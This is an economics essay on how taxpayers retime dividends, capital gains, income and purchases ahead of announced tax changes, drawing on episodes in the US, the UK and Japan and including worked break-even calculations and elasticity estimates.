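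The later tax rise helps a little here, because share prices rose strongly in both 2012 and 2013. *Taxing the Rich More* (Saez 2016) uses Social Security records to follow the wages of the top 0.1 per cent of earners, including their profits from options. Their share of all wages jumped in 2012 and dropped in 2013, and the records show a similar spike in 1992. A booming market cannot explain the 2013 drop, so it seems likely that the tax also caused part of the 1992 surge, though we cannot tell from the later episode how large a part.

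### The false alarm of 2010

Executives can choose when to exercise their options, but the company decides when shareholders receive a dividend. A 2003 law had cut the top tax rate on dividends from 38.6 to 15 per cent, but the lower rate was due to expire at the end of 2010. *Whose Taxes Matter?* (Krupa and Utke, 2019) describes the uncertainty about what would happen next. The Obama administration wanted to raise taxes, but the economy was only beginning to recover from the financial crisis, and Congress was deadlocked. Obama signed a two-year extension on 17 December 2010, two weeks before the lower rate was due to expire. Until then, companies could be sure that the 15 per cent rate would apply only to dividends they paid by the end of the year.

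Many companies paid dividends early, before they knew whether taxes would rise. Hanlon and Hoopes (2014), in *What do firms do when dividend tax rates change?*, examined payments by American companies in the last months of 2010 and of 2012. In both periods they found a surge in *special dividends*, one-off payments on top of the regular ones. Companies also moved regular dividends from their usual January date to December, a shift that Hanlon and Hoopes believed they were the first to document. Both responses were more likely at companies where insiders, such as senior managers, owned a relatively large part of the shares. Hanlon and Hoopes found no average change in share buybacks, the other main way companies return cash to their owners.

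Krupa and Utke explain why these payments are good evidence of a response to tax. Managers are reluctant to cut a regular dividend once they have raised it, so an increase commits the company for years, whereas they can pay a special dividend, or pay a January dividend in December, without any such commitment. The period before each deadline was also short, so changes in profits or the wider economy had little time to distort the comparison.

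Monthly figures suggest that the response in 2010 was modest. *The Impact of Special Dividend Announcements, Insider Ownership, and Tax Increases* (Mellet, 2013), a student thesis at New York University, gives Standard and Poor's counts of special dividends announced by companies listed on American exchanges. There were 53 in October 2010 and 97 in November. These were the highest figures for those months between 2004 and 2011, but together they exceeded the average by only about 39. The highest December figure was in 2007, a year with no such deadline. Some of the excess in 2010 may also have come from companies that had saved cash during the financial crisis and now felt able to pay it out.

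It can make sense to act before a tax rise that may never happen, as long as a mistake costs little. Suppose that the tax rate on a payment is *t0* this year, that it will be *t1* next year with probability *p*, and that the interest rate is *r*. Taking the payment now means paying *t0* a year sooner, which costs *r* × *t0* in interest. Waiting brings an expected extra tax of *p* × (*t1* − *t0*). Acting early is therefore worthwhile when

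p > r × t0 / (t1 − t0).

At 5 per cent interest, a shareholder in 2010 who feared that the tax rate on dividends would rise from 15 to 39.6 per cent should have wanted her dividend early if she thought the chance of the rise was above about 3 per cent. If she feared a rise to only 20 per cent, the threshold was 15 per cent. For an executive deciding in late 1992 whether to exercise her options before a rise from 31 to 39.6 per cent, the threshold was about 18 per cent, and somewhat higher if she also valued the chance to hold them for longer.

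When the rise did not come, shareholders had paid 15 per cent tax on dividends that would have been taxed at the same rate a few weeks or months later. They lost almost nothing, and their companies could pay dividends early again in 2012. Acting early on a change that never comes costs more when it requires buying materials or equipment. A developer who paid extra for chips to train a model before a proposed compute cap would not get that money back if the cap never became law, so she would need to think the cap much more likely than the companies needed to think the tax rise.

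How certain a tax rise is also seems to affect what companies do. *Uncertainty and Firm Dividend Policy* compares 2010 with 2012, when a tax rise was much more certain. In 2012, companies were less likely than in 2010 to start paying regular dividends, but more likely to start paying special ones. Its explanation is that companies surer of the deadline could use special dividends to benefit from the low rate before it ended, without committing to further payments.

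### The rush before January 2013

The temporary rates were due to expire at the end of 2012. Without a new law, the top rate on dividends would return to 39.6 per cent. In March 2010 Congress had also enacted a surtax of 3.8 per cent on the investment income of high earners, starting in January 2013. The two changes would have raised the top rate from 15 to 43.4 per cent. The law that Obama signed on 2 January set the rate at 20 per cent for the highest incomes, or 23.8 per cent with the surtax. A shareholder who acted in November was therefore trying to avoid an extra tax of up to 28.4 cents on each dollar of dividends, but the actual increase was 8.8 cents.

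Mellet's counts of announcements show a much larger response than in 2010.

| Month | Average, 2004–2011 | 2012 | Excess in 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October | 37 | 54 | 17 |
| November | 74 | 228 | 154 |
| December | 181 | 483 | 302 |

Companies made 291 announcements in the first nine months of 2012, in line with earlier years, and would normally have made about 292 in the last three. They made about 473 more than that, which is nearly ten months of normal activity at about 583 a year. The surge in capital gains of 1986 was similar by this measure, at nearly eleven months' worth before any allowance for rising share prices.

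But these figures count announcements, so a tiny company's payment counts as much as a giant retailer's. They may also include some payments that had little to do with the deadline. Mellet kept only dividends that were payable by the end of the year and came from companies on the two main exchanges. After checks against company press releases, 320 announcements remained.

Fortune's *Don't believe the hype about special dividends*, published on 6 December 2012, used a different count to reach the opposite conclusion. The research firm Birinyi Associates had found that only fifteen companies in the S&P 500, the index of the largest American companies, had announced a special dividend since 1 October. Eleven of them had also paid one in the previous three years. Special dividends announced in 2012 totalled $13 billion, less than in 2010 ($14 billion) or 2007 ($23 billion).

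The two counts are compatible. Mellet's source covers companies of every size, so most of the rush must have been among companies too small for the S&P 500. Fortune also published its article with most of December still to come. Birinyi's three-year test would treat a company as a habitual payer if it had paid a special dividend in late 2010, perhaps to beat the earlier deadline. And the count would miss regular dividends that companies moved from January to December.

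Still, Fortune had a reasonable point that it is hard to tell which payments the deadline caused. The casino company Wynn Resorts approved a special dividend of $7.50 a share in October 2012, and its founder, Steve Wynn, complained to investors about high taxes at the time. But the company had paid a special dividend in six of the previous seven years, including one of $8 a share in 2010, so it would quite possibly have paid one in 2012 anyway. The dollar figures also suggest that, at least until early December, the rush was much more unusual in the number of companies taking part than in the amount they paid.

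### Borrowing to pay early

Companies without spare cash could borrow to pay a special dividend. In November 2012, non-financial companies with good credit ratings sold more than $100 billion of bonds, a monthly record. The Wall Street Journal reported at the time that companies were using bond sales to finance payouts. Low interest rates gave them another reason to borrow, so the tax deadline can explain only part of the record.

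Suppose a company borrows $100 million at 4 per cent and pays it out to its shareholders in December. If they all pay the top tax rate, they save $8.8 million compared with the rates that came into force, or $28.4 million compared with the rates they had feared. The loan costs $4 million a year in interest, and the company can repay it out of profits that it would otherwise have distributed at the higher tax rate. If it repays the loan within two years, the tax saved exceeds the interest, even without counting what the shareholders earn on the money in the meantime.

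A pension fund that owns shares does worse. It pays no tax on dividends, so it saves nothing, but it still bears part of the interest through its share of the profits. *Misaligned Tax Incentives* (2022) examines how companies funded these payments and treats the mix of shareholders as a clue to managers' motives. If many owners gain nothing from the lower tax rate, managers who own shares may be paying the dividend mainly for their own benefit.

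Krupa and Utke tested whether such investors discouraged companies from paying dividends early, using a classification of institutional investors, such as funds, by how much tax affects their decisions. Companies with more tax-insensitive institutions among their owners were less likely to pay early, and paid less when they did. But companies were generally more likely to pay early the more shares insiders owned, even when tax-insensitive institutions also owned a lot. The exception was companies with many "dedicated" institutions, which monitor management closely, where special dividends did not increase with insider ownership.

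This evidence supports Hanlon and Hoopes's view that managers took shareholders' taxes, including their own, into account. It is less clear that untaxed shareholders lost out, because they could share in any gain in the share price. In Mellet's sample, share prices beat the wider market by an average of 2.2 per cent over the five days around the announcement. *Pricing Firms’ Responsiveness to Shareholder Tax Incentives* also finds that prices rose by more than the tax saving alone could explain, and suggests that investors value companies that respond to what shareholders want.

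### Top incomes in 2012 and afterwards

People moved other income into 2012 as well as dividends. The tax changes of January 2013 raised the top rate on income from capital by about 9.5 percentage points and on income from work by about 6.5, mostly for the top 1 per cent of earners. Saez estimated from published tax statistics that these earners shifted about 11 per cent of their 2013 income into 2012, or about 1.3 months of income. They had to move most of it in the eight weeks after the election.

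In his data, the top 1 per cent received 19.6 per cent of all reported income in 2011, including capital gains. Their share rose to 22.8 per cent in 2012 and fell back to 20.0 per cent in 2013. The shares of the groups just below them, who faced little or none of the tax rise, did not spike. Capital gains accounted for most of the movement, but dividends responded about as strongly in proportion to their size.

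The ability to retime income was heavily concentrated at the very top. Saez estimated short-run elasticities by comparing 2012 with 2013:

| Group or kind of income | Short-run elasticity |
|---|---|
| Top 1 per cent, all income | 1.16 |
| Top 1 per cent without the top 0.1 per cent | 0.45 |
| Top 0.1 per cent | 1.84 |
| Top 0.01 per cent | 2.18 |
| Top 1 per cent, capital gains only | above 3 |
| Top 1 per cent, wages and salaries only | 0.44 |

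These are elasticities with respect to the share kept after tax, and they mostly reflect changes in when people took income. For dividends, they may overstate how sensitive people were, because Saez divides the response by the tax rise that happened, while shareholders in November 2012 faced a possible rise about three times as large.

His equivalent figure for capital gains in 1986 is around 10. He suggests that people responded more strongly then because they had more notice. That is plausible for owners who needed time to find a buyer. But the two episodes also differed in other ways, and two cases are too few to show how much notice matters.

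Dividends had not changed in response to the 1993 tax rise. Saez explains that shareholders could save more tax at that time if a company kept its profits and they sold shares at a gain than if it paid dividends. He also suspects that the 2003 dividend tax cut taught companies to use special dividends, and that private equity funds had since become skilled at extracting cash from companies they controlled. If so, a government that used the 1993 response to predict the 2013 response would have missed one of the main ways people acted early.

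High earners also passed up some large and well-publicized opportunities to save tax. Gifts to charity reduce taxable income, so donors could have saved more by waiting until 2013, when rates were higher, but donations by the top 1 per cent rose in 2012 and fell in 2013 along with their incomes. Many high earners could also have paid tax on their retirement savings at 2012 rates by converting a traditional account, which is taxed on withdrawal, into one taxed at the time of conversion. Conversions rose in 2012, but only a small minority of those eligible made one.

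To find out how much of the response lasted, Saez compared 2011 with 2015. He assumed that without the tax rise, the top 1 per cent's share would have kept growing by 0.75 percentage points a year, as it had from 2009 to 2011. The next table applies that trend to each year.

| Year | Share of income on Saez's trend | Actual share | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 20.35% | 22.8% | +2.45 |
| 2013 | 21.10% | 20.0% | −1.10 |
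| 2014 | 21.85% | 21.4% | −0.45 |
| 2015 | 22.60% | 22.0% | −0.60 |

By 2015, the actual share was only slightly below the trend. Saez calculates a medium-term elasticity of 0.26 from this gap, less than a quarter of the short-run figure. He estimates that changes in behaviour cost the government at most 20 per cent of the extra revenue it would have collected if nobody had reacted.

He acknowledges that the trend is the weakest part of the estimate. The top share jumped in 2010 but slipped slightly in 2011, so a straight line through those years is an unreliable basis for a four-year forecast. If he extends the slower trend from 1978 to 2011, the elasticity becomes −0.44, which would imply that the tax rise increased top incomes. His 2015 figures were also preliminary.

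Even if the trend is right, the gap in 2015 may not be a lasting response. The excess in 2012 was 2.45 points, but the shortfall in 2013 was less than half of that. By the end of 2015, the shortfalls had added up to 2.15 points, close to the original excess. Perhaps high earners had brought forward some capital gains from 2014 and 2015 as well as from 2013. In that case, the lasting response would be even smaller than Saez's estimate, and the shortfalls would have taken about three years to offset the excess, whereas most of the early income arrived in two months.

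## British top earners bring income forward before the 50 per cent rate of 2010

In its April 2009 Budget, Britain's Labour government announced that it would raise the tax rate on income above £150,000 from 40 to 50 per cent in April 2010. The British tax year starts on 6 April, so the roughly 300,000 people who would pay the new rate had most of the 2009-10 tax year to take income at the old one. That gave them much longer to prepare than the Americans who hurried to take income in the last weeks of 2012.

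The government described the new rate as temporary. In March 2012 its successor announced a cut to 45 per cent from April 2013, which gave people a reason to delay income as well. Browne and Phillips (2017) point out that high earners' reported income therefore did not settle at its long-run level in any year. Their paper, *Updating and critiquing HMRC's analysis of the UK's 50% top marginal rate*, is a working paper from the Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS). HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, had published its own evaluation of the 50 per cent rate in 2012.

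### Which incomes moved

Dividends were the easiest income to move, because most of them go to people who run companies they own. An owner-manager whose company has the cash can pay herself two years' dividends in March and nothing for the next twelve months, without changing how the business runs. An employee can bring a bonus forward only if her employer agrees, and banks had a reason to refuse because a one-off bank payroll tax made bonuses less attractive to pay in 2009-10. A monthly salary is harder still to move, since employers normally pay it as people do the work.

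The tax returns fit this pattern. The total income of people who made more than £150,000 rose by 14 per cent in 2009-10 and fell by 25 per cent in 2010-11 (Browne 2012, *The 50p income tax rate*). Their dividends rose by 78 per cent and then fell by 73 per cent, which left them at just under half their 2008-09 level.

### HMRC's estimate of how much moved

HMRC estimated the counterfactual from the incomes of people just below the threshold, who had between £115,000 and £150,000, and from share prices. It used data from 1995-96 to 2008-09 to find how the incomes of the higher group normally moved with the other two:

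growth in top incomes = 1.116 × growth in the comparison group's incomes + 0.382 × growth in share prices.

For example, if the comparison group's incomes rose by 5 per cent and share prices by 10 per cent, the equation would predict a 9.4 per cent rise in top incomes.

According to figures quoted in the BBC's *Budget 2012* (2012), people with incomes above £150,000 declared £116 billion in 2009-10 and £87 billion in 2010-11, when the model predicted £107 billion. HMRC concluded that they had moved £16 billion to £18 billion of income into 2009-10. That is about two months of normal income, compared with the 1.3 months that Saez estimated for the top 1 per cent of Americans in 2012. The British had more notice and faced a larger tax rise.

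The comparison group had weaknesses, as Browne explained at the time. Someone who cut her income from £160,000 to £140,000 to avoid the new rate would move from the higher group to the comparison group, which would make the difference between them look larger. The comparison group also faced a tax rise in April 2010, when the government began to withdraw the tax-free allowance from people with incomes above £100,000.

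### Why the shift cost only about £1 billion

The people who moved income still paid 40 per cent tax on it, so the government lost only the ten-point difference between the two rates, which comes to £1.6 billion on £16 billion. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the government's independent forecaster, arrived at a lower figure. OBR (2012) estimated the effect on the tax due for each year as follows.

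| Tax year | Effect on tax due (£ billion) |
|---|---|
| 2009-10 | +6.1 |
| 2010-11 | −5.0 |
| 2011-12 | −1.4 |
| 2012-13 | −0.6 |
| Total | −0.9 |

The lower figure suggests that some of the income would not have faced the full ten-point rise. Even so, the shift greatly changed revenue in individual years, and the Treasury left it out of its final costing of the policy in March 2010. The Treasury assumed that the new rate would raise £7.5 billion if nobody reacted, but only £2.6 billion after changes in behaviour.

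The most likely reason for the omission is the Treasury's method. It used a single elasticity of 0.35 with respect to the share kept after tax, which implied that high earners would report 5.9 per cent less income. This kind of elasticity measures how the income people report changes once the new rate is in force, and does not measure the income they report a year early. The best British evidence also came from tax changes between the 1960s and the 1980s, which governments had generally introduced as soon as they announced them. However, the Treasury could have taken the American experience of 1992 as a warning.

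The OBR's June 2010 forecast allowed for an effect of around £1 billion on *self-assessment*, the system in which people file a return and pay most of the tax after the year has ended. This was too little. Because of the delay in payment, tax on the dividends brought forward into 2009-10 first pushed receipts above the forecast in 2010-11, and the resulting drop in dividends then pushed them below it in 2011-12.

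### How fast did the shift unwind?

HMRC also wanted to know how much the 50 per cent rate would raise in the long run. Some of the £20 billion missing from 2010-11 had been brought forward, and the rest was a lasting response, such as working less or leaving the country. The lasting response would be £2 billion if all £18 billion of the income brought forward had come out of 2010-11, but £11 billion if half of it had come from later years. HMRC had only one year of returns to help it choose between such estimates.

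HMRC looked at people whose income from a particular source had varied by less than 30 per cent over the previous three years. Suppose an owner normally took £100,000 a year in dividends but took £250,000 in 2009-10. HMRC assumed that she could bring forward no more than a full year's dividends from 2010-11. It therefore attributed £100,000 of the extra £150,000 to that year and the other £50,000 to later years.

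By this method, 45 per cent of the early dividends and 85 per cent of the early employment income came from 2010-11. HMRC also applied the 85 per cent figure to all other income. It attributed £12.3 billion of the £18 billion, or about 70 per cent, to 2010-11. That left a lasting response of £7.7 billion, or around 8 per cent of income on HMRC's unrounded figures. The share kept after tax had fallen from 60 to 50 per cent, a drop of 17 per cent, so the elasticity was 0.48.

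These percentages imply that dividends made up only about two-fifths of the income that moved, but the OBR's *The effect of dividend forestalling on self assessment receipts* (2017) describes that income as mostly dividends. If the OBR is right, less than 65 per cent of the total came from 2010-11, and the lasting response was larger than HMRC thought.

The revenue estimate is very sensitive to the elasticity. The OBR adopted 0.45, close to an earlier IFS estimate of 0.46. The OBR's figure implied that the 50 per cent rate would raise only about £0.6 billion in 2012-13, and that a rate of around 48 per cent would raise the most revenue. With an elasticity slightly higher than HMRC's, the 50 per cent rate would have lost money.

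### The Institute for Fiscal Studies tries again

Browne and Phillips redid HMRC's estimates with fuller data. In early 2012 HMRC had only the returns that people filed on time, which it scaled up. On those figures, incomes in the comparison group, just below the threshold, appeared to rise by 6 per cent in 2010-11, because more of the group had filed promptly than in the year before. The complete data showed a fall of 4 per cent, so some of the fall above the threshold would probably have happened anyway. Browne and Phillips therefore estimated that £16.2 billion of income was missing in 2010-11, well below HMRC's figure. Their estimate of the income brought forward hardly changed, at £17.1 billion.

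High earners' incomes should have recovered strongly in 2011-12 if most of the income brought forward had come from 2010-11. Their incomes grew by about 7 per cent that year, but so did the comparison group's. In 2014 the OBR attributed much of the rise in top incomes in 2011-12 to the end of the unwinding. The comparison group's growth makes that explanation less convincing.

Browne and Phillips therefore tried another way of working out which years the early income came from. If someone who normally took £100,000 in dividends still took £60,000 in 2010-11, Browne and Phillips counted only the missing £40,000 as having come from that year. On this basis, 45 per cent of the early income came from 2010-11 and about a sixth from 2011-12, while the rest had yet to be offset by lower income. The table shows how the elasticity depends on this choice. The last column assumes that people also delayed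 income from 2011-12 until the 2013 tax cut, in the same amount as they had brought forward from that year.

| Where the early income came from | Elasticity, 2010-11 | Elasticity, 2011-12 | 2011-12, allowing for delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% from 2010-11, 30% from 2011-12 (HMRC's speed) | 0.31 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| 45% from 2010-11, about 17% from 2011-12 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| All from these two years, split evenly | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.40 |

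In the last row, the 0.40 comes from a slightly different split, with 62 per cent from 2010-11.

HMRC's speed of unwinding gives an elasticity that almost triples in a year, which Browne and Phillips find implausible. They prefer the middle row, where both figures are high enough to imply that the 50 per cent rate lost money. But their method would wrongly count a fall in someone's 2010-11 income as unwinding if she had retired early, which is a lasting response. It would make the opposite mistake for someone whose business was growing, because her normal income would be higher than her average in earlier years.

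Another approach is to look for assumptions that give the same lasting response in both years, and the 62 per cent split comes close. On that split, a rough calculation from Browne and Phillips's figures puts the 2010-11 elasticity at about 0.4, the same as their figure for 2011-12 with delay. That is lower than HMRC's estimate and would mean that the 50 per cent rate raised some money. Browne and Phillips call this split arbitrary, and people may have taken longer than a year to adjust. Still, the fuller data do not necessarily imply a stronger lasting response.

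The estimate of what top incomes would have been without the 50 per cent rate was just as uncertain. In its equation, HMRC assumed that top incomes do not grow when the comparison group's incomes and share prices are flat. When Browne and Phillips dropped that assumption and measured share prices over the calendar year, their estimate of the income brought forward fell from £17.1 billion to £10.1 billion, and most of the elasticities rose above one. Each version of the equation uses twelve yearly observations. Allowing for this, the 95 per cent range for the elasticity runs from below zero to around two, so the data are consistent with the 50 per cent rate raising or losing a substantial amount of revenue.

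The rise and fall in dividends is strong evidence that people moved income, which the totals alone would barely establish.

### Delay before the cut to 45 per cent

The cut announced in March 2012 gave high earners a year's notice of a lower rate. This time, income was unusually low before the change took effect and unusually high afterwards. An employer that normally paid bonuses in March could let its staff pay 45 per cent instead of 50 by waiting only a few weeks, until the new tax year began.

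The OBR's forecast assumed from the start that people would move about £6.25 billion of income from 2012-13 into 2013-14, at a one-off cost to the government of £100 million to £200 million. It expected the delay to reduce receipts from PAYE, the tax that employers deduct from pay, by £2.4 billion in 2012-13. It later revised the reduction to £1.7 billion, which corresponds to about £3.4 billion of pay at a 50 per cent tax rate. People probably delayed more income than that in total, because tax on dividends is mostly collected through self-assessment rather than PAYE.

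### The dividend tax rise of 2016

In July 2015 the government announced that it would raise dividend tax rates by 7.5 percentage points from April 2016. This gave owner-managers about eight months to take dividends at the old rates. Forecasters now had HMRC's study of the 50 per cent rate. They scaled its results to the smaller rise and the different group of taxpayers, and predicted that people would bring forward £7.6 billion of dividends.

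When the tax returns arrived, HMRC put the figure at £10.7 billion, about 40 per cent more. As before, the estimate depends on how fast dividends would have grown anyway. The OBR assumed growth of 20 per cent for taxpayers with incomes above £150,000 and less for everyone else. It acknowledged that people had retimed dividends so often in recent years that it was hard to say what normal growth was.

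The OBR estimated that the early dividends raised receipts by £4.0 billion in 2016-17 and would reduce later receipts by £4.8 billion. The difference of £0.8 billion is almost exactly 7.5 per cent of £10.7 billion. About a seventh of that saving went to 100 people, who had taken an average of £30 million each out of their companies and saved more than £1 million each.

HMRC expected about 80 per cent of the unwinding to happen in the first year. It based this estimate on how much each person's dividends had grown before the tax rise, not on the dividends they took afterwards. The estimate is therefore open to the same objection that Browne and Phillips raised to HMRC's work on the 50 per cent rate.

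### Capital gains and the October 2024 Budget

On 30 October 2024 the government raised the main rates of capital-gains tax from 10 to 18 per cent and from 20 to 24 per cent, effective the same day. The OBR's *Behavioural responses to capital tax measures* (2024) notes that investors could not act between the announcement and the change. But many had expected a rise for weeks or months, and some sold before the Budget. Developers who expected a compute cap might likewise bring training forward, even if the government introduced the cap without notice.

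The government did give notice of one increase. The lower rate for people selling their own businesses would rise from 10 to 14 per cent in April 2025 and to 18 per cent a year later. The number of people using this rate rose from 42,000 to 61,000 in 2024-25, according to HMRC figures reported by Pollitt (2026) in *Wealthy investors drive record £24.2bn Capital Gains Tax bill*.

HMRC published the totals for 2024-25 on 27 August 2026. Gains rose by 82 per cent to a record £127.3 billion, and the tax due on them rose by 89 per cent to £24.2 billion, according to Evelyn Partners' *Capital gains tax liabilities soar by 89% to record amount in 2024/25*. The size of the excess depends on the year used for comparison. If gains would otherwise have stayed at their 2023-24 level of about £70 billion, the excess was £57 billion, or nearly ten months' worth of gains, which would put it close to the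 American surge of 1986. But 2023-24 was a poor year, and the excess is only about £33 billion, or a little over four months' worth, when compared with the £93.9 billion that HMRC's *Capital Gains Tax commentary* (2024) gives for 2021-22.

Not all of this was early selling, because the government had also cut the amount of gains that each person can make tax-free, which brought another £4.8 billion of gains into the tax. Financial Planning Today's *CGT receipts spike 89% as payer numbers hit all time high* reports that HMRC attributes the increase mainly to this cut, the higher main rates, the coming rise for business owners and the speculation before the Budget. Of these, only the cut to the tax-free allowance comes with a separate amount.

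Forecasters had expected a smaller surge. The OBR's *CGT supplementary release Jan 2025* (2025) estimated that sales ahead of the Budget had added around £2 billion to receipts for 2024-25. The tax due for that year was about £11 billion higher than the year before, though the higher rates after 30 October account for part of that. Most of the money reached the government in January 2026. In November 2025 the OBR forecast £20.3 billion of receipts for 2025-26, and in March 2026 it raised this to £22 billion, according to Ross Martin's *Spring Forecast 2026 at a glance* (2026).

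The OBR's *Capital gains tax* (2025) lists the amount of early selling, and how quickly its effect will reverse, among the main judgements in its forecast. The OBR's income tax forecasts also include an assumption about forestalling. This is a clear improvement on March 2010, but the amounts remain hard to predict. The forecast for the 2013 delay was about 40 per cent too high, while early dividends in 2015-16 were about 40 per cent above forecast.

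Capital-gains tax was a rumoured "front-runner" for another increase in the Budget of 28 October 2026, but the government left the headline rates alone (Professional Adviser, *Budget 26*, 2026). Laurence Field of the accountancy firm Crowe had told Pollitt in August that such rumours were "the dream solution for a revenue-hungry government", because they prompt people to sell and pay tax. But the government would have collected much of that tax in later years anyway. If HMRC keeps to its usual timetable, it will publish figures for 2026-27 gains in the summer of 2028.

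## Japanese households buy before the consumption tax rises

Unlike British owner-managers who take dividends early, shoppers who buy goods before a sales tax rise have to store them, which limits how much spending they can bring forward. Japan's consumption tax shows how tight that limit is. It is a value-added tax on most goods and services, and shops pass it on in their prices. It began at 3 per cent in 1989, and the government raised it to 5 per cent on 1 April 1997, 8 per cent on 1 April 2014 and 10 per cent on 1 October 2019.

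The announcement dates are less clear. Parliament approved the 1997 rise in late 1994, but only on condition that the economy recovered first. The upper house passed a further bill in June 1996, but the opposition promised before the October election to postpone the rise, and the government settled the matter only in its December budget. *Measuring Intertemporal Substitution* (Cashin and Unayama, 2012) therefore dates the announcement to the last quarter of 1996. The announcement of the next rise is easier to date, because Prime Minister Shinzo Abe confirmed the rise on 1 October 2013, six months before it took effect. Cashin and Unayama argue that households could not have predicted his decision.

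The rise to 10 per cent has no single announcement date. Households had years of warning that it was coming but were much less certain when. In March 2014, Daiwa Institute of Research (2014) still expected it in October 2015. A year later the planned date was April 2017, and the Bank of Japan was already allowing for early buying in its forecasts (Central Bank News, *BOJ maintains stance, trims growth*, 2015). The government then postponed the rise again. *消費税率引き上げが個人消費に与える影響* (Fujita 藤田, 2019) reports that even in March 2019 the government was keeping open the option of another delay if a shock on the scale of the Lehman Brothers collapse occurred.

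Once the date of the tax rise was firm, households knew almost exactly what would happen to prices that day. Prices of taxed goods and services rose by just under 2 per cent between March and April 1997. A government policy text on the Tokyo Foundation's website contrasts this with Europe, where sellers choose when to raise prices after a tax change and there is no large rush to buy beforehand.

### What households bought early

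In *The Household Expenditure Response to a Consumption Tax Rate Increase*, Cashin (2017) estimated how far spending in 1997 departed from its normal level, after adjusting for the season and changes in each household. He sorted purchases by how long they last, and counted clothing as a durable along with refrigerators and furniture.

| Type of spending | March 1997 | April 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Durables | +23% | −13% |
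| Storable goods, such as detergent and noodles | +9% | −7% |
| Perishable food and services | +1.5% | little change |

Durable spending was also 8 per cent above normal in February. The excess over the two months adds up to 31 per cent of a normal month's spending, or about nine days' worth. For storable goods, the excess was less than three days' worth.

Spending on furniture and household appliances rose most in March, followed by consumer electronics. Among storable goods, spending on toilet paper and detergent rose more than spending on food and drink, which keep less well once opened. Spending on air conditioners fell in July, apparently because some households had planned several months ahead and bought them in March.

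Car purchases barely changed, whereas Americans later rushed to buy electric cars before a tax credit expired. Cashin suggests that the trouble of disposing of the old car put people off. A change may also be hard to detect in a household survey, since few families buy a car in any given month.

Japan's Cabinet Office found that strong car sales lifted spending on durable goods from the autumn of 2013, ahead of the 2014 tax increase, and that appliance sales added to this early in 2014. On one of its two methods, total consumption in January to March 2014 was 2.6 per cent above trend. Durables contributed 1.8 percentage points, non-durable goods 0.5 and semi-durables such as clothing 0.4, while services were slightly below trend.

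The tax did not cause all of this directly. Carmakers brought out new models to attract buyers, and sales of other models stayed almost flat. Computer imports rose partly because the maker of an operating system was about to stop supporting it.

The rush also affected producers and importers. Imports of air conditioners and other electrical goods rose in late 2013, and imports of durables fell the following spring. The Cabinet Office's *Monthly Economic Report Executive Summary (July 2014)* (2014) still gave the drop in demand after the early buying as a reason for weak industrial production. Early buying can therefore change when factories produce goods, even if households use them no sooner.

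The Cabinet Office reports that in September 2019, the month before the tax rose, sales at electronics shops in many regions were at least 70 per cent higher than a year earlier. In October they were about 20 per cent lower. Daiwa Institute of Research (2019) also found early buying of cars and homes, and at department stores and drugstores, but less than before the previous rises. AMRO, a research body that monitors East Asian economies, reports that spending on services stayed fairly steady.

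### Buying early and consuming early

If a family buys ten bottles of detergent in March but washes as much as usual, its purchases jump while its consumption stays the same. Cashin and Unayama wanted to know how much people change the timing of their consumption, not just their purchases, when they know that prices will rise.

The data come from a government survey in which about 8,000 households a month report their spending, each for six months in a row. The sample covers 129,380 households between April 1992 and March 2002. The estimate leaves out durables and storable goods so that stocking up doesn't affect it. It covers only what people use up roughly when they pay for it, such as fresh fruit, restaurant meals and taxi rides. Such goods and services make up more than half of taxed spending.

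Some stocking up remains even there, because people can buy fruit on 31 March and eat it on 1 April. Cashin and Unayama use the timing of spending to separate this from a real shift in consumption. Stocking up raises spending only in March. If people shift their consumption to when prices are low, it is higher throughout the months before the rise, then drops in April and stays lower.

Spending on this group fell by 2.16 per cent between March and April 1997, while its prices rose by 2.39 per cent. Of that fall, 1.66 points came from the end of the temporary March increase, and only 0.51 points were a step down. Dividing 0.51 by 2.39 gives 0.21, which is the *intertemporal elasticity of substitution*, the percentage by which people shift consumption toward the cheaper period for each 1 per cent difference in price. Ignoring the March increase and using the whole fall would have given about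 0.9, making people look more than four times as willing to change when they consume.

The estimate is imprecise. Cashin's later paper gives a 95 per cent range of −0.48 to 0.90 for the published version, which includes both no shift and a fairly large one. To narrow the range, he built a model of a household that buys all three types of goods and fitted it to what people spent in 1997. This gave an elasticity of 0.13, with a range of 0.05 to 0.20. With a higher elasticity, durable spending would have stayed lower after the tax rise, but it returned to its old level within a few months.

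The narrower range is reliable only if the model is. One reason to trust the model is that it also predicted spending fairly well around New Zealand's 1989 tax rise from 10 to 12.5 per cent. Cashin and Unayama attribute the small March increase in spending on perishables and services mainly to stocking up, but in his own paper Cashin doubts this because he finds no matching drop in April. He thinks that people spend more on other things when they buy durables.

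Cashin had also studied three tax rises in New Zealand, each with a different length of notice. In all three, people spent more than usual only in the last month before the increase. Extra notice may have helped American investors find buyers for their assets in 1986, but it did not lengthen the buying rush in New Zealand.

### Replacing a refrigerator six months early

Suppose a family owns a refrigerator that will last another six months. A new one costs ¥150,000 before tax and will last ten years. If the family buys now at 5 per cent tax, it pays ¥157,500. If it waits until the old one fails, it pays ¥162,000 at 8 per cent, so buying now saves ¥4,500.

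But the family then gives up six months of use from the old refrigerator, and the new one will wear out six months sooner. Spread over 120 months, the new refrigerator costs about ¥1,310 a month, so six months of use are worth nearly ¥7,900. The family would lose about ¥3,400 by buying early, and slightly more after counting the interest lost by spending the money sooner.

The most that it should bring the purchase forward, ignoring interest, is

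life of the new appliance × (new tax rate − old tax rate) / (1 + old tax rate).

For this refrigerator, the limit is 120 × 0.03 / 1.05, or about three and a half months. For a sofa that lasts twenty years, it is nearly seven months. For the 1997 rise from 3 to 5 per cent, the refrigerator's limit is a little over two months, which fits the rise in durable spending in February and March. Someone setting up a first home has no old refrigerator to discard early and can reasonably buy further ahead.

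Detergent keeps, so a family that buys it early gives up only storage space and interest, but avoiding three points of tax on a ¥500 bottle saves just ¥15. In Cashin's model, the cost of holding extra stock rises with the square of the amount, so doubling the extra stock quadruples the cost. Households can buy fresh fish only a day or two ahead, and they can't store taxi rides at all.

A developer facing a compute cap could not save unused chip time for later, but it could store a finished model for years.

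### How much was brought forward

Japan's Cabinet Office estimated early buying at about ¥2 trillion before the 1997 tax rise, or 0.7 per cent of a year's consumption, and at ¥2.5 trillion to ¥3 trillion before the 2014 rise, or 0.8 to 1.0 per cent. That is between two and a half and four days of normal consumption. By comparison, British high earners brought forward about two months of income before the 50 per cent rate, and American investors realized nearly eleven months' worth of extra gains in 1986.

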